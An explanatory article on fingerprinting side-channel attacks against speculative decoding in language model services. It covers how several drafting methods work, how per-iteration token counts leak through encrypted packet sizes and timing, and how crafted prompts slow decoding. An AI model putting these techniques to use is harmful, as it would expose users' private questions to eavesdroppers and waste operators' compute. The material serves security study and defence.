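# Fingerprinting attacks on speculative decoding in large language models

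## How language models guess ahead and stream their answers

Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by using a fast procedure to guess the next few tokens (words or word fragments), which the large model then checks together. An observer who cannot read an encrypted answer may still be able to identify the question from how often those guesses were right. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested this on four speculative decoding methods, at a setting that keeps a model's answers fairly stable. For each method, they picked the right question out of a set of 50 more than 75% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

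Even with the encryption intact, information leaks because of two ordinary engineering decisions: to guess ahead and to send the answer piece by piece as the model writes it.

### Why writing is slow and checking is cheap

A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run needs the token from the previous run, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs in sequence.

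The chips spend most of each run reading the model's parameters from memory, which they must do again for every token. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* that the model's size divided by the memory bandwidth sets the minimum time per token in ordinary generation. Their example was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which took 14.1 milliseconds per token on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

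Newer hardware has the same problem. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B300 and measured 2.15 milliseconds per token for a single user. A chip that used the same power only for arithmetic would need about 1.9 microseconds. They attribute the difference to moving data and to the layers of software between the model and the chip. Their company is designing a rival processor, and they concede that a hand-tuned serving stack would cut the B300's disadvantage by about half, which would still leave it several hundred times slower than the arithmetic-only chip.

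Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle for much of the time. Once the parameters have arrived from memory, applying them to five positions in the text takes barely longer than applying them to one. Chen and colleagues explain why for each part of the computation. The large matrix multiplications are still limited by memory speed when the number of positions is small. The attention mechanism, which relates each new token to the earlier ones, reads the same stored record of those earlier tokens however many positions the model is scoring. The messages between chips are so short that their fixed delay matters more than their length.

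The large model can score five tokens in one run, but only if those tokens already exist. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) explains that a model generates tokens sequentially but can score them in parallel, so the five tokens must come from somewhere else.

### One round of guessing and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, turned this into a working method at Google, and Chen and colleagues arrived at the same core idea independently. The large model whose output the user receives is the target model. One round, or iteration, goes like this:

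1. The cheap procedure, often a much smaller language model, proposes k draft tokens that continue the text.
2. The target model runs once over the text and the draft, and gives its own probability distribution for each of the k draft positions and for the position after them.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right and accepts or rejects each token. At the first rejection it discards that token and all the later ones, since those continued a text that no longer exists, and draws a replacement.
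4. If every draft token passes, the software draws one further token from the last distribution, which the same run has already supplied.

Each iteration therefore produces at least one token and at most k + 1. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, generating a 38-token sentence about the Nikkei share index took 9 runs of the target model, instead of the 38 that ordinary generation would have needed. The first run produced five tokens.

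The standard rule accepts a draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where q(x) is the probability that the draft model gave the token and p(x) is the probability that the target model gives it at the same position. A token therefore always passes unless the draft model gave it a higher probability than the target model does. After a rejection, the software draws the replacement from the leftover distribution, which is max(0, p(x) − q(x)) for every token, rescaled to sum to one.

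This rule preserves the target model's probabilities even though the draft model proposes the tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The target model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the draft model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The draft model proposes "yes" with probability 0.9, and the rule accepts it with probability 0.6/0.9, so "yes" is output with probability 0.6. The draft model proposes "no" with probability 0.1, and the rule always accepts it. In the remaining 0.3 of cases, the rule rejects "yes" and the replacement is drawn from the leftover distribution, which contains only "no". The total probability of "no" is therefore 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, the same as in the target model.

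The general proof works the same way. Token x is output as an accepted guess with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). It is output as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), because the probability of a rejection cancels the rescaling of the leftover distribution. The two probabilities add up to p(x) for any q.

Bad guesses slow generation but don't affect the quality of the text. An operator can take guesses from almost any source, such as a small model, a store of old text, or an extra part attached to the target model. Leviathan and colleagues even tried a table that predicts each token from only the previous one. For translation into German, its guesses were right about one time in five, which was enough for a speed-up of a quarter. The guarantee also means that a user can't tell from the finished answer which tokens were guesses. However,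 someone watching the answer arrive may be able to tell, because the number of tokens each iteration yields affects how the answer arrives.

### How many tokens a round yields

The chance that a draft token passes is the overlap between the two models' distributions, the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens. In the example with "yes" and "no" it is 0.7. The overlap varies with position in the text. It is large where both models strongly favor the same next token and small where the next token is too hard for the draft model to predict.

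For an average, suppose for a moment that it stays fixed at some acceptance rate a. Every iteration yields a first token for certain. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on up to the last possible token, which needs all k guesses to pass. The expected number of tokens per iteration is the sum of these:

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four draft tokens, this comes to about 3.4 tokens at a = 0.8 and about 1.9 at a = 0.5. The difference visible to an outside observer is larger than these averages suggest, because about 41 per cent of iterations yield the full five tokens at a = 0.8, compared with only about 6 per cent at a = 0.5.

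Real systems fall in this range. Leviathan and colleagues found acceptance rates mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 when the draft model was about a hundredth the size of the target model. Chen and colleagues, who used four draft tokens per iteration, found that the rate varied with the kind of text. Speculative decoding made Chinchilla 1.92 times faster at summarising news articles and 2.46 times faster at writing code. Their draft model took 1.8 milliseconds per token, so an iteration lasted roughly 21 milliseconds. The reported speeds therefore imply about 2.8 tokens per iteration for the summaries and 3.7 for the code. The first explanation Chen and colleagues offer for the difference is that code is full of stock phrases that a small model can complete.

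They also mention that the two tasks ran with different sampling settings, and that code often splits into shorter tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of content. But the settings cannot explain the whole difference, because the summarising task's speed-up rose only to 2.01 when it ran with no randomness, the condition most favourable to guessing.

The fixed rate in the formula is a simplification, as Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge. It does little harm when predicting average speed, which was their purpose, but an eavesdropper can exploit the variation it leaves out. If every draft token in every answer had the same chance of passing, the sequence of token counts would be noise, and an observer could learn little from it beyond the answer's length. Because the chance depends on the text, a sequence such as 5, 5, 1, 2, 5, 1 roughly shows where the answer was predictable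 and where it was not. The sequence of token counts per iteration over one whole answer is its speculation trace.

With four draft tokens, each iteration can take one of five values, so a trace of a hundred iterations could carry at most about 230 bits. Noise and repetition will take up most of that capacity, but an attacker can lose nearly all of it and still tell 50 questions apart, which takes fewer than six bits.

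### Temperature

Much of that noise comes from temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token. At 1, it draws from the model's distribution unchanged, and in between it favours the likelier tokens more than that distribution does. Leviathan and colleagues treat any such setting as an adjustment to p and q made before the acceptance rule is applied, so the guarantee about the output holds at every temperature.

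Lower temperatures usually make guessing easier. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation tests, the smallest draft model had an acceptance rate of 0.75 at temperature 0 and 0.62 at temperature 1. For one pair of dialogue models, however, the rate was 0.71 at both temperatures.

Temperature matters to an eavesdropper mainly because it affects how much the trace varies when the same question is repeated. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, which produces nearly the same trace. Raising the temperature makes both vary more. When Wei and colleagues attacked EAGLE, one of the four methods they targeted, their accuracy fell from 77.6 per cent at temperature 0.3 to 24 per cent at temperature 1.0. Even at temperature 0, answers may not repeat exactly. Chen and colleagues warn that a tiny numerical difference can change one token, after which two answers to the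 same question may diverge completely.

### What streaming and encryption leave in view

Chat services stream their answers, sending tokens as the model produces them so that the user can begin reading at once. Carlini and Nasr note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do this. Streaming spreads the answer over many packets, the units in which a network carries data. If the server sends the tokens of one iteration together, an iteration with more correct guesses makes a larger packet. If it sends them separately, they arrive in a quick burst. Sending the complete answer in one piece would keep this trace of the guesses inside the data centre.

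Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, encrypts the packets. It guarantees that the user is talking to the right server, that nobody can alter the data unnoticed, and that only the two ends can read it. However, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, states that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". TLS allows the two ends to disguise the length by adding extra bytes, called padding, but does not require it.

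A person on the network path sees a series of unreadable packets, each with a size, an arrival time and the addresses of its sender and receiver. The addresses are enough to identify the traffic of a particular chatbot provider. Carlini and Nasr say this person could be a dishonest internet provider, someone who has broken into a router along the way, or someone with a device on the same wireless network. Such a person is a passive eavesdropper, who records packets without changing them.

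Security researchers call this kind of observable a side channel because it unintentionally reveals information about protected content. Carlini and Nasr cite earlier work that used encrypted traffic to identify the websites people visited, the language they spoke on internet calls, and in some cases the phrases they used. The usual technique is fingerprinting, in which the attacker records the traffic of known items in advance and then looks for the closest match to an unknown one. Language models add side channels of their own, some unrelated to guessing ahead.

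Speculative decoding borrows its idea from speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it knows whether it will need the result. Wei and colleagues recall that speculative execution led to Spectre, a family of attacks that use timing to recover secret data the processor touched while following a wrong guess. In speculative decoding, however, a wrong guess does not read secret data by mistake, and only the success rate of the guesses leaks.

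### What the attack needs

The success rate of a model's guesses is much less useful to an attacker than a password. Inferring a user's question from it requires four assumptions, and the attack fails if any of them is false.

1. The number of successful guesses depends on the content of the answer. The gap between code and news summaries points that way, but separating two medical questions demands a far finer dependence.
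2. An eavesdropper can see that number through the encryption, or at least something that rises and falls with it.
3. The same question gives a similar trace each time, and other questions give different ones. A high temperature threatens the repetition, and a large pool of possible questions makes look-alikes more common.
4. The attacker can collect traces to train on beforehand. That takes access to the same system, or one that behaves like it, and some idea of what people are going to ask. In the experiment behind the opening figures, the attacker had the complete list of 50 questions.

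## How BiLD, lookahead decoding, REST and EAGLE make their guesses

The attack works only if the number of correct guesses depends on the content of the answer. This dependence varies by method because the guesses come from different sources. BiLD gets them from a small language model, lookahead decoding from the target model's own rough attempts at later text, REST from a store of existing documents, and EAGLE from the target model's internal state.

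The speculation trace lists the token count for each iteration in order. Wei and colleagues also use the term for the packet sizes used in place of these counts when the traffic is encrypted. Engineers usually report only the average count, but two answers with the same average can have very different traces.

The order of easy and hard tokens matters as well as their number. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) replaces the single average acceptance rate with a separate chance r for each guess, given that all the guesses before it have passed. The expected number of accepted guesses is then r_1 + r_1·r_2 + r_1·r_2·r_3 and so on. If three guesses have chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the iteration yields 2.95 tokens on average, counting the token that the target model always adds. If the hard token comes first (0.3, 0.9, 0.9), the average is only 1.81. A hard token therefore lowers the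 yield more at the start of a draft than at the end. Its position in the draft depends on how many tokens every earlier iteration yielded, so a small change of wording early in an answer can move the boundaries of many later iterations.

### BiLD: a small model with a supervisor

BiLD is short for Big Little Decoder. Kim, Mangalam and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder*, started from the observation that a small model could match one roughly ten times its size if the large model replaced about a fifth of its tokens. The small model therefore writes most of the text, and the large one steps in now and then:

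1. The small model writes tokens one at a time. Before keeping each one, the software checks the probability of the small model's most likely next token.
2. If that probability is below a set level, the fallback threshold, the software runs the large model once over everything written so far. It also does so when the small model has written ten tokens in a row.
3. The software compares the two models at each position the small model has filled. It looks for the earliest token where the mismatch exceeds a second level, the rollback threshold. The mismatch is the negative logarithm of the probability that the large model gives to the small model's token.
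4. If it finds such a token, it deletes that token and everything after it, and puts the large model's choice in the gap. Otherwise it keeps the whole run and adds the large model's choice for the next position.

An iteration can yield anything from one token to eleven.

BiLD's rollback rule is more lenient than the standard acceptance rule, and it ignores the probability that the small model gave the token. For news summarisation, Kim and colleagues tried rollback thresholds from 2 to 6. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 2 keeps any token to which the large model gives a probability of at least 13.5 per cent, and a threshold of 6 lowers that minimum to about 0.25 per cent. If the small model gives a token a probability of 90 per cent and the large model gives it 15 per cent, the standard rule would accept it one time in six, while BiLD at a threshold of 2 would always keep it.

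BiLD's output is therefore a blend of two models and, unlike the standard method's output, is not guaranteed to follow the large model's probabilities. Kim and colleagues regard the blend as an advantage. In one German-to-English test, it scored 40.54 BLEU, against 40.32 for the large model alone.

Both thresholds affect the trace. The fallback threshold ends a draft as soon as the small model's confidence falls below it, so the length of an iteration shows where the text is uncertain, even when the large model accepts every guess. The rollback threshold removes a source of noise because the same guess in the same place is either always accepted or always rejected. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024), whose experiments include a version of BiLD with the standard random acceptance step, describes the original rollback as deterministic in this way. Under the standard rule, at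 any temperature above 0, the software may accept a guess in one run and reject it in the next.

BiLD works well where the next word is obvious to a small model and badly where several words would fit. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model calling writing "hard" and the other "difficult". Neither is wrong, but the disagreement can cause a rollback. In their tests, translation had a fallback rate of 21 per cent and a rollback rate of 1.6 per cent, while summarising had rates of 32 per cent and 6.4 per cent. The two tasks used different pairs of models, so content explains only part of the gap. Training the small model to imitate the large one's outputs raised the average speed-up from 1.50 to 1.61 times. Retraining the small model this way also changes the traces, which would make an attacker's old recordings less useful.

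### Lookahead decoding: the target model's own scraps

Lookahead decoding (LADE) guesses tokens without a second model or a store of text. *Break the Sequential Dependency of LLM Inference Using Lookahead Decoding* (Fu, Bailis and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on Jacobi decoding, an older idea that treats the next m tokens as m unknowns to solve for at once. Jacobi decoding fills all m positions with random tokens and runs the model over them. It then replaces each token with the model's most likely choice, given the current tokens to its left, and repeats until no token changes.

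The first position is correct after one run because it depends only on text that already exists. The second is correct after at most two runs, and so on, so the procedure never takes more than m runs. It rarely takes many fewer, because the model often produces a correct phrase in the wrong position and the next run overwrites it.

Lookahead decoding saves those phrases in a pool of short token sequences, called n-grams, which it collects from the Jacobi procedure's successive attempts at a window of upcoming positions. It files each n-gram under its first token. When the latest token of the real answer matches that first token, lookahead decoding takes the n-grams filed there as guesses. The target model checks several of them side by side in the same run that extends the Jacobi window.

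Fu and colleagues recommend n-grams of five tokens. The key is already in the text, which leaves four guesses, so an iteration yields between one and five tokens. Most yield one, so a typical trace is mostly ones with occasional larger counts. To match their measurements, they used a simple model in which about one iteration in three has a useful guess and the rest produce a single token.

The bursts occur in repetitive text. Lookahead decoding achieved its best speed-up on a single graphics processor, 2.3 times, in code completion, which Fu and colleagues attribute to repeated tokens. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), which splits one model across machines on a long-distance network, reports between 1.2 and 1.6 tokens per step, depending on the type of content. It reports that lookahead guesses often succeed on code, templates and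 repetitive passages.

The user's question can also affect the trace directly. Fu and colleagues tested a version that adds n-grams from the prompt to the pool, and the average on varied chat questions rose from 1.96 to 2.05 tokens per iteration. In that version, an answer that echoes the question's wording would produce hits that a paraphrase of the same question might not. However, the Jacobi window starts with random tokens, so even a word-for-word repeat of an answer may not give exactly the same trace.

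### REST: looking up what usually comes next

He, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *REST*, replaced the draft model with a search. The name stands for retrieval-based speculative decoding. Their datastore for programming held 2.7 million samples of Python code, and the one for chat held about 774,000 conversations with ChatGPT. An iteration has four steps:

1. The software takes the last 16 tokens of the text and looks for an exact copy in the datastore. If there is none, it tries the last 15, then the last 14, until something matches.
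2. It collects the text that followed each match, up to ten tokens.
3. It merges these continuations into a tree, in which continuations that begin alike share a branch, and keeps the 64 commonest entries.
4. The target model scores the whole tree in one run. The software draws the target model's own token at each position and follows the tree for as long as the drawn token is on it. The first token that is not on the tree ends the iteration but stays in the answer.

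Each iteration yields between one and eleven tokens, because the longest branch holds ten guesses and the target model adds one token. The guesses have no draft probabilities to compare with the target model's. A guess succeeds when the target model samples one of the tree's candidates for the next token, so the chance of success is the total probability that the target model gives those candidates.

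REST can guess a phrase only if its datastore contains it, so it can miss a phrase that is entirely predictable from the conversation. He et al. give the example of variable names a programmer has invented, and the same would apply to an unusual surname or the name of a new drug. Stock phrases and boilerplate code succeed because people have written them before. REST ran 2.12 to 2.36 times as fast as ordinary generation on programming problems and 1.62 to 1.77 times as fast on chat, although the models and datastores also differed between the two.

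The trace depends on the datastore as well as the text. On the programming problems, the average rose from 1.96 tokens per iteration with a 0.9-gigabyte datastore to 2.65 with a 27-gigabyte one, so the same model answering the same questions would leave different traces with each. The trace therefore carries information about the datastore, which a malicious user can exploit.

### The same sentence under two methods

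Suppose a medical chatbot replies, "Take Zolvane with a full glass of water. Take Zolvane at night." Zolvane is an invented drug, and for simplicity, each word and full stop counts as one token. The answer has 14 tokens whichever method produces it.

REST's datastore contains plenty of health advice but no mention of Zolvane. REST therefore fails to guess the name, and it also fails to guess the next word because no stored text continues from the name. Once the answer reaches "with a full", REST retrieves "glass of water" and the full stop. The target model accepts all four guesses and adds "Take". When Zolvane comes up a second time, REST again misses the name and the word after it.

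Lookahead decoding starts with an almost empty n-gram pool, so at first it generates one token at a time. By the time it reaches "glass", the Jacobi attempts have formed "of water", which the target model accepts. When "Take" appears again, the pool still holds an n-gram from the first sentence that begins "Take Zolvane with". The target model accepts "Zolvane", rejects "with" and supplies "at" instead.

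| Method | The answer, with a slash between iterations | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| REST | Take / Zolvane / with / a full / glass of water . Take / Zolvane / at / night . | 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 1, 1, 2 |
| Lookahead decoding | Take / Zolvane / with / a / full / glass / of water . / Take / Zolvane at / night / . | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1 |

REST produces its long burst on the stock phrase, while lookahead decoding correctly guesses the repeated name, where REST misses for the second time. Traces from one method would therefore be a poor guide to the other's, even if the answers were word for word the same.

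### EAGLE: reading the target model's state

A language model processes its input in layers, and its last step converts a long list of numbers into a probability for every token. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EAGLE*, call this list a feature. They found that features follow one another more regularly than tokens do. EAGLE therefore attaches a small network to the target model and trains it to predict the next feature instead of the next token. The target model's last step then converts the predicted feature into token probabilities.

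The next feature is hard to predict from earlier features alone because it also depends on which token is sampled. After "I", for example, the target model may sample "am" or "always". EAGLE therefore gives its draft network the sampled token along with the earlier features. With a target model of 7 billion parameters, a draft network that used only tokens gave a speed-up of 1.5 times, one that used only features gave 1.9 times, and one that used features and the sampled token gave 2.8 times.

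To draft further ahead, the small network feeds its predicted feature and the chosen token back into itself. It proposes several tokens for the same position, which produces a tree that the target model checks in one run. A tree d levels deep yields at most d + 1 tokens per iteration. Errors build up as the network reuses its own predictions. Zhang and colleagues measured single-chain drafts with the same 7-billion-parameter model and found an acceptance rate of 0.79 when the network had only true features to work from and 0.67 when four of them were its own predictions.

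EAGLE guesses better than the other methods, but how well it guesses still depends on the text. At temperature 0, all six chat models that Zhang and colleagues tested generated the most tokens per iteration for code, fewer for school maths and the fewest for general instructions. One 13-billion-parameter model averaged 4.52, 4.03 and 3.83 tokens, respectively. The researchers attribute the higher figures for code to its fixed templates, which are easy to draft.

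The original EAGLE always uses a tree of the same shape. *EAGLE-2* (2024) lets the shape change with the context, so that a simple prompt such as "10+2=" gets only one candidate, "1", for the next position. As *TAPS* (2026) describes it, EAGLE-2 multiplies the draft network's probabilities along the path to each candidate and extends the tree from the candidates with the highest products. A second-level candidate reached through probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, well above a first-level alternative at 0.1. The tree therefore grows deep where the text looks predictable and wide where it does not. *EAGLE-3* (2025) keeps this flexible tree and also combines features from several layers of the target model. *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts combining these features among the main ways designers have improved drafts.

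### How much the counts vary between kinds of text

The designers of these methods mostly tested them on different questions with different models, so their figures are hard to compare. In *SPEED-Bench*, Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on the same 880 prompts, 80 in each of 11 categories. They work for NVIDIA, which leads development of one of the serving systems and two of the draft models in the study.

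The table gives average tokens per iteration for one target model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, at temperature 0. Each iteration had three draft tokens, so the highest possible value is 4. N-gram copying, the simplest method, reuses whatever followed the same words earlier in the text.

| Kind of text | N-gram copying | Small draft model | EAGLE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.54 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
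| Summarising | 1.36 | 2.47 | 2.59 |
| Maths | 1.43 | 2.43 | 2.45 |
| Question answering | 1.21 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Multilingual | 1.91 | 2.59 | 1.71 |
| Roleplay | 1.15 | 2.14 | 2.04 |

Roleplay, where the next token is hard to predict, had the lowest average in eight of the ten combinations of model and method that Abramovich and colleagues tested. Multilingual was the best category for n-gram copying but the worst for EAGLE-3. A likely reason for the EAGLE-3 result is that its draft network usually has a vocabulary reduced to about 32,000 tokens to save time. About 22 per cent of the tokens in the multilingual answers were missing from that vocabulary. The draft network can't propose a missing token, so its guess is always wrong when one comes next. With this drafter, an attacker might be able to recognise an answer in another language from its counts alone.

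Abramovich and colleagues found another sign of the dependence while checking a common shortcut, which is to test a serving system with random tokens. Sometimes the model treated the input as noise and replied with a stock acknowledgement, which was very easy to guess. At other times it picked out a word and wrote a coherent reply about it, which was usually harder to guess. On average, the random prompts made a system with speculative decoding look 23 per cent faster than it was on real text.

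All these figures are averages over many prompts, and questions about two different diseases would fall in the same row of the table. The order of the counts within each answer could distinguish them, since it depends on where an unfamiliar drug name ends a draft or where the model accepts a familiar warning in full.

### Prompts that make the guesses fail

Something other than the text, such as the length of the prompt, could cause the differences between categories. In three studies from 2026, researchers ran a stricter test. They kept the models and software fixed, added a short crafted string to the prompt, and measured how many guesses still succeeded. They were studying a different threat, in which an attacker wastes a company's computing time, and they had full access to the target model while crafting the strings.

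In *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduced the average number of tokens per iteration on school maths problems from 6.03 to 3.68. Answers took 62.3 per cent longer to generate, while accuracy fell only from 82.1 to 80.2 per cent. The reported times and speeds imply that the answers stayed about the same length. A string found by random search reduced the average less, to 5.02 tokens, but lowered accuracy further, to 70.1 per cent.

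The same string also worked on other tasks. For code, the average fell from 5.89 to 3.97 tokens per iteration, and for news summaries from 2.54 to 2.03. Wang and colleagues explain that summaries yield fewer tokens than code even without the attack because they allow many phrasings, so the draft and target models often choose different words. The 141.8 per cent slowdown on code overstates the effect on guessing, because the answers also became about two-thirds longer, judging by the reported times and speeds. The share of programs that passed their tests also fell, from 82.9 to 68.3 per cent, and the summaries lost most of their overlap with the reference versions.

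Jones and colleagues tried seven methods on three tasks. When the model always chose the most likely token, their stronger attack cut the speed-up by 12.2 to 36.8 per cent, depending on the task. The largest effect was on EAGLE-3 in the summarising task, where the target model had to run 3.2 times as often per token. When the model drew tokens at random, some of the attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary generation.

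The studies disagree about whether an attacker can slow decoding without making the answer worse. Sun and colleagues report a substantial fall in tokens per iteration with output quality intact, whereas Jones and colleagues found that most of the slowdown disappeared when they preserved quality. Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues crafted a separate string for each prompt and put it at the very end, while Jones and colleagues used one string for a whole task and placed it inside a document the model was processing.

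The maths result of Wang and colleagues is the most relevant to fingerprinting. The answers were about as long and nearly as accurate as before, but the count per iteration fell by 39 per cent. Besides the length and quality of an answer, the success of the guesses therefore depends on its exact wording and on how the prompt affects the draft model, neither of which a user would notice.

### Which methods serving systems use

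Companies that run language models mostly rely on shared serving software, such as vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Abramovich and colleagues tested four of the methods built into such software: n-gram copying, a separate small draft model, EAGLE-3, and multi-token prediction, in which the target model's developers train extra drafting layers as part of the model. They call EAGLE-3 "arguably the most widely adopted" method. Several recent open models include multi-token prediction, among them DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron-3. According to the *EAGLE-3* paper, the original EAGLE inspired DeepSeek's use of it.

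Of the four methods in the fingerprinting experiments, EAGLE is the most clearly established in production software in 2026. Wei and colleagues attacked it on a remote vLLM server, but ran BiLD, lookahead decoding and REST as research prototypes, each on a single graphics processor. Abramovich and colleagues did not include those three among the methods they tested on production software, though some operators may still use them. Closely related methods are in use. Drafting with a separate model resembles BiLD without its special thresholds, and n-gram copying reuses earlier text, as REST and lookahead decoding do.

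Production settings also reduce what a trace can contain. Serving systems usually process many users' requests in a batch, and they then draft a single chain of tokens instead of a tree. Busier systems have less spare compute for checking guesses. With a batch of 32 requests, n-gram copying made Llama 3.3 slower than it was without guessing. In a test of EAGLE-3 on vLLM, three-token drafts worked best for small batches and one-token drafts for large ones. With one draft token, every count in the trace is either 1 or 2, so an iteration can reveal at most one bit, compared with two bits for a three-token draft.

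Even so, anyone who receives the answer can easily obtain the counts. Abramovich and colleagues measured acceptance by counting the new tokens in each piece of the streamed response, and treated a piece with more than one token as a successful guess. They did not need access to the inside of the serving software.

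## What an eavesdropper can see of the guesses

Unlike the person receiving the answer, an eavesdropper on the network path sees only encrypted packets. How much these reveal about the speculation depends on how the server packs tokens into them.

### One packet per iteration

When an iteration ends, the serving software turns the new tokens into text, wraps the text in a message with some session details, and passes the message on for encryption. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain what this does to its size. The ciphers in common use with TLS typically combine the message with a stream of pseudo-random bytes, one for one, so the encrypted version is longer than the original only by a constant:

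encrypted size = original size + C

Some servers send all the tokens of an iteration in one packet. The Zolvane reply from the previous section shows how clearly an eavesdropper can then see the token count. REST produced the reply's 14 tokens in eight iterations. Suppose each character takes one byte, a word's token includes the space before it, and the wrapper and encryption add 100 bytes to every packet.

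| Text in the iteration | Tokens | Bytes of text | Packet size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | 4 | 104 |
| Zolvane | 1 | 8 | 108 |
| with | 1 | 5 | 105 |
| a full | 2 | 7 | 107 |
| glass of water. Take | 5 | 21 | 121 |
| Zolvane | 1 | 8 | 108 |
| at | 1 | 3 | 103 |
| night. | 2 | 7 | 107 |

The five-token burst is easy to spot from packet size, but the two-token iterations are harder to identify because "a full" makes a smaller packet than the single token "Zolvane". Across the eight packets, the correlation between size and token count is 0.93, on a scale where 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Without the five-token burst, the correlation falls to 0.34.

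Wei and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.747 between token count and packet size in one real response generated with lookahead decoding. Token count therefore accounts for about 56% of the variation in packet size in that sample. A different decoding method or text could easily give another value.

A loose correlation between packet size and token count may be good enough for fingerprinting, because the attacker only compares packet sizes with others recorded earlier and never has to convert them into token counts. Differences in token length weaken the correlation, but they may help the attacker because they repeat when the model repeats an answer. "Zolvane", for example, adds eight bytes every time it appears. It is therefore hard to tell whether a successful attack has detected the guesses or just the lengths of the words.

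### One packet per token

Other servers, including ChatGPT's as Wei and colleagues describe it, send each token in its own packet. Each packet's size then depends on the length of one token, and the number of correct guesses affects the timing instead. If each of REST's iterations took 30 milliseconds, the first three packets would arrive 30 milliseconds apart. The next two would arrive almost together, and five more would arrive in a burst after another gap.

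Carlini and Nasr built their attack on the delays between packets, called inter-arrival times. They assume encryption hides everything from the eavesdropper except when each packet arrives. In their basic test, they requested only 150 tokens per answer so that the answer's length could not reveal the question.

An eavesdropper can also use the gaps between packets to group them by iteration. Wei and colleagues modified the vLLM server to send tokens separately, then added together the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. They chose that window to suit the delays on their network. The window has to be shorter than the time between iterations, because if a server finished an iteration every 20 milliseconds, a 55-millisecond window would combine several of them.

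Regrouping can make the counts easier to see than they were in the first design. Each token now has its own wrapper, so the total size depends far more on the number of tokens than on the length of the words. In the example, the five-token burst adds up to 521 bytes and "a full" to 207, compared with 108 for "Zolvane". The eavesdropper still needs the timing gaps to know which packets belong together. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) classes the leak as one of packet sizes and iteration boundaries, in which timing may play a part without being the only channel.

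### Wrappers and merged packets

A wrapper of constant size does little to protect the user, because it adds the same number of bytes to every packet. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) handled formats that were harder to decode. The OpenAI and Microsoft services they tested sent the whole answer so far in each message, so the researchers subtracted each message's size from the next one's. ChatGPT's website split messages that outgrew a packet, but always at the same point, so the split was easy to undo. Microsoft's Copilot sent a preamble of varying length with the first token, so the researchers could not work out the sizes of the first two tokens and had to proceed without them.

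Merging iterations before encryption destroys more information. If the server in the example sent iterations in pairs, the counts 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 1, 1, 2 would become 2, 3, 6, 3. The first two packets would both be 112 bytes, although one holds two tokens and the other three. Merging after encryption hides less, because TLS divides its data into records and leaves each record's length readable. An eavesdropper can therefore separate two records that travel in the same packet. McDonald and Bar Or took their measurements from these record lengths.

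They also estimated how many tokens 28 commercial models sent per network event, assuming 4.52 characters to a token. For 21 of the models, the average was about one. The other seven averaged from 2.2 to more than 55, with Claude 3 Haiku at 6.0 and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash at the top.

A server that guesses ahead successfully and sends each iteration in one packet would average well above one token per packet. The 21 models that averaged one were therefore either running without speculative decoding or sending its tokens separately, in which case the trace of guessing would have been in the packet timing. A higher average is ambiguous, because a server may group tokens for reasons unrelated to guessing. McDonald and Bar Or think servers probably do this to reduce the number of network events or screen updates.

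### Leaks that resemble this one

Researchers have found several other ways for information to escape from a language model service, and some of them affect the same packets.

The total length of an answer can reveal information even if the service does not stream. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) considers a network eavesdropper who knows what task the user has given the model, such as translation from English. The eavesdropper counts the tokens if the service streams, and otherwise estimates the number from the response time, since ordinary generation takes roughly the same time for every token.

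Languages differ in how many tokens they need to express the same content, so an attacker can infer the target language of a translation from the bytes per token and the ratio of output to input length. With one translation model and ten possible languages, the attack was right 48 per cent of the time after one request and 82.5 per cent after 50 requests from the same user. In a separate test on GPT-4o, an attacker could use response time alone to tell which of two categories the model had assigned to a text 74.7 per cent of the time, because the model's explanations tended to be longer for one category than for the other.

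This attack uses totals for the whole answer, whereas a speculation trace has a value for every iteration. Speculative decoding would probably make the estimate from response time less accurate, because two answers with the same number of tokens can take different numbers of iterations.

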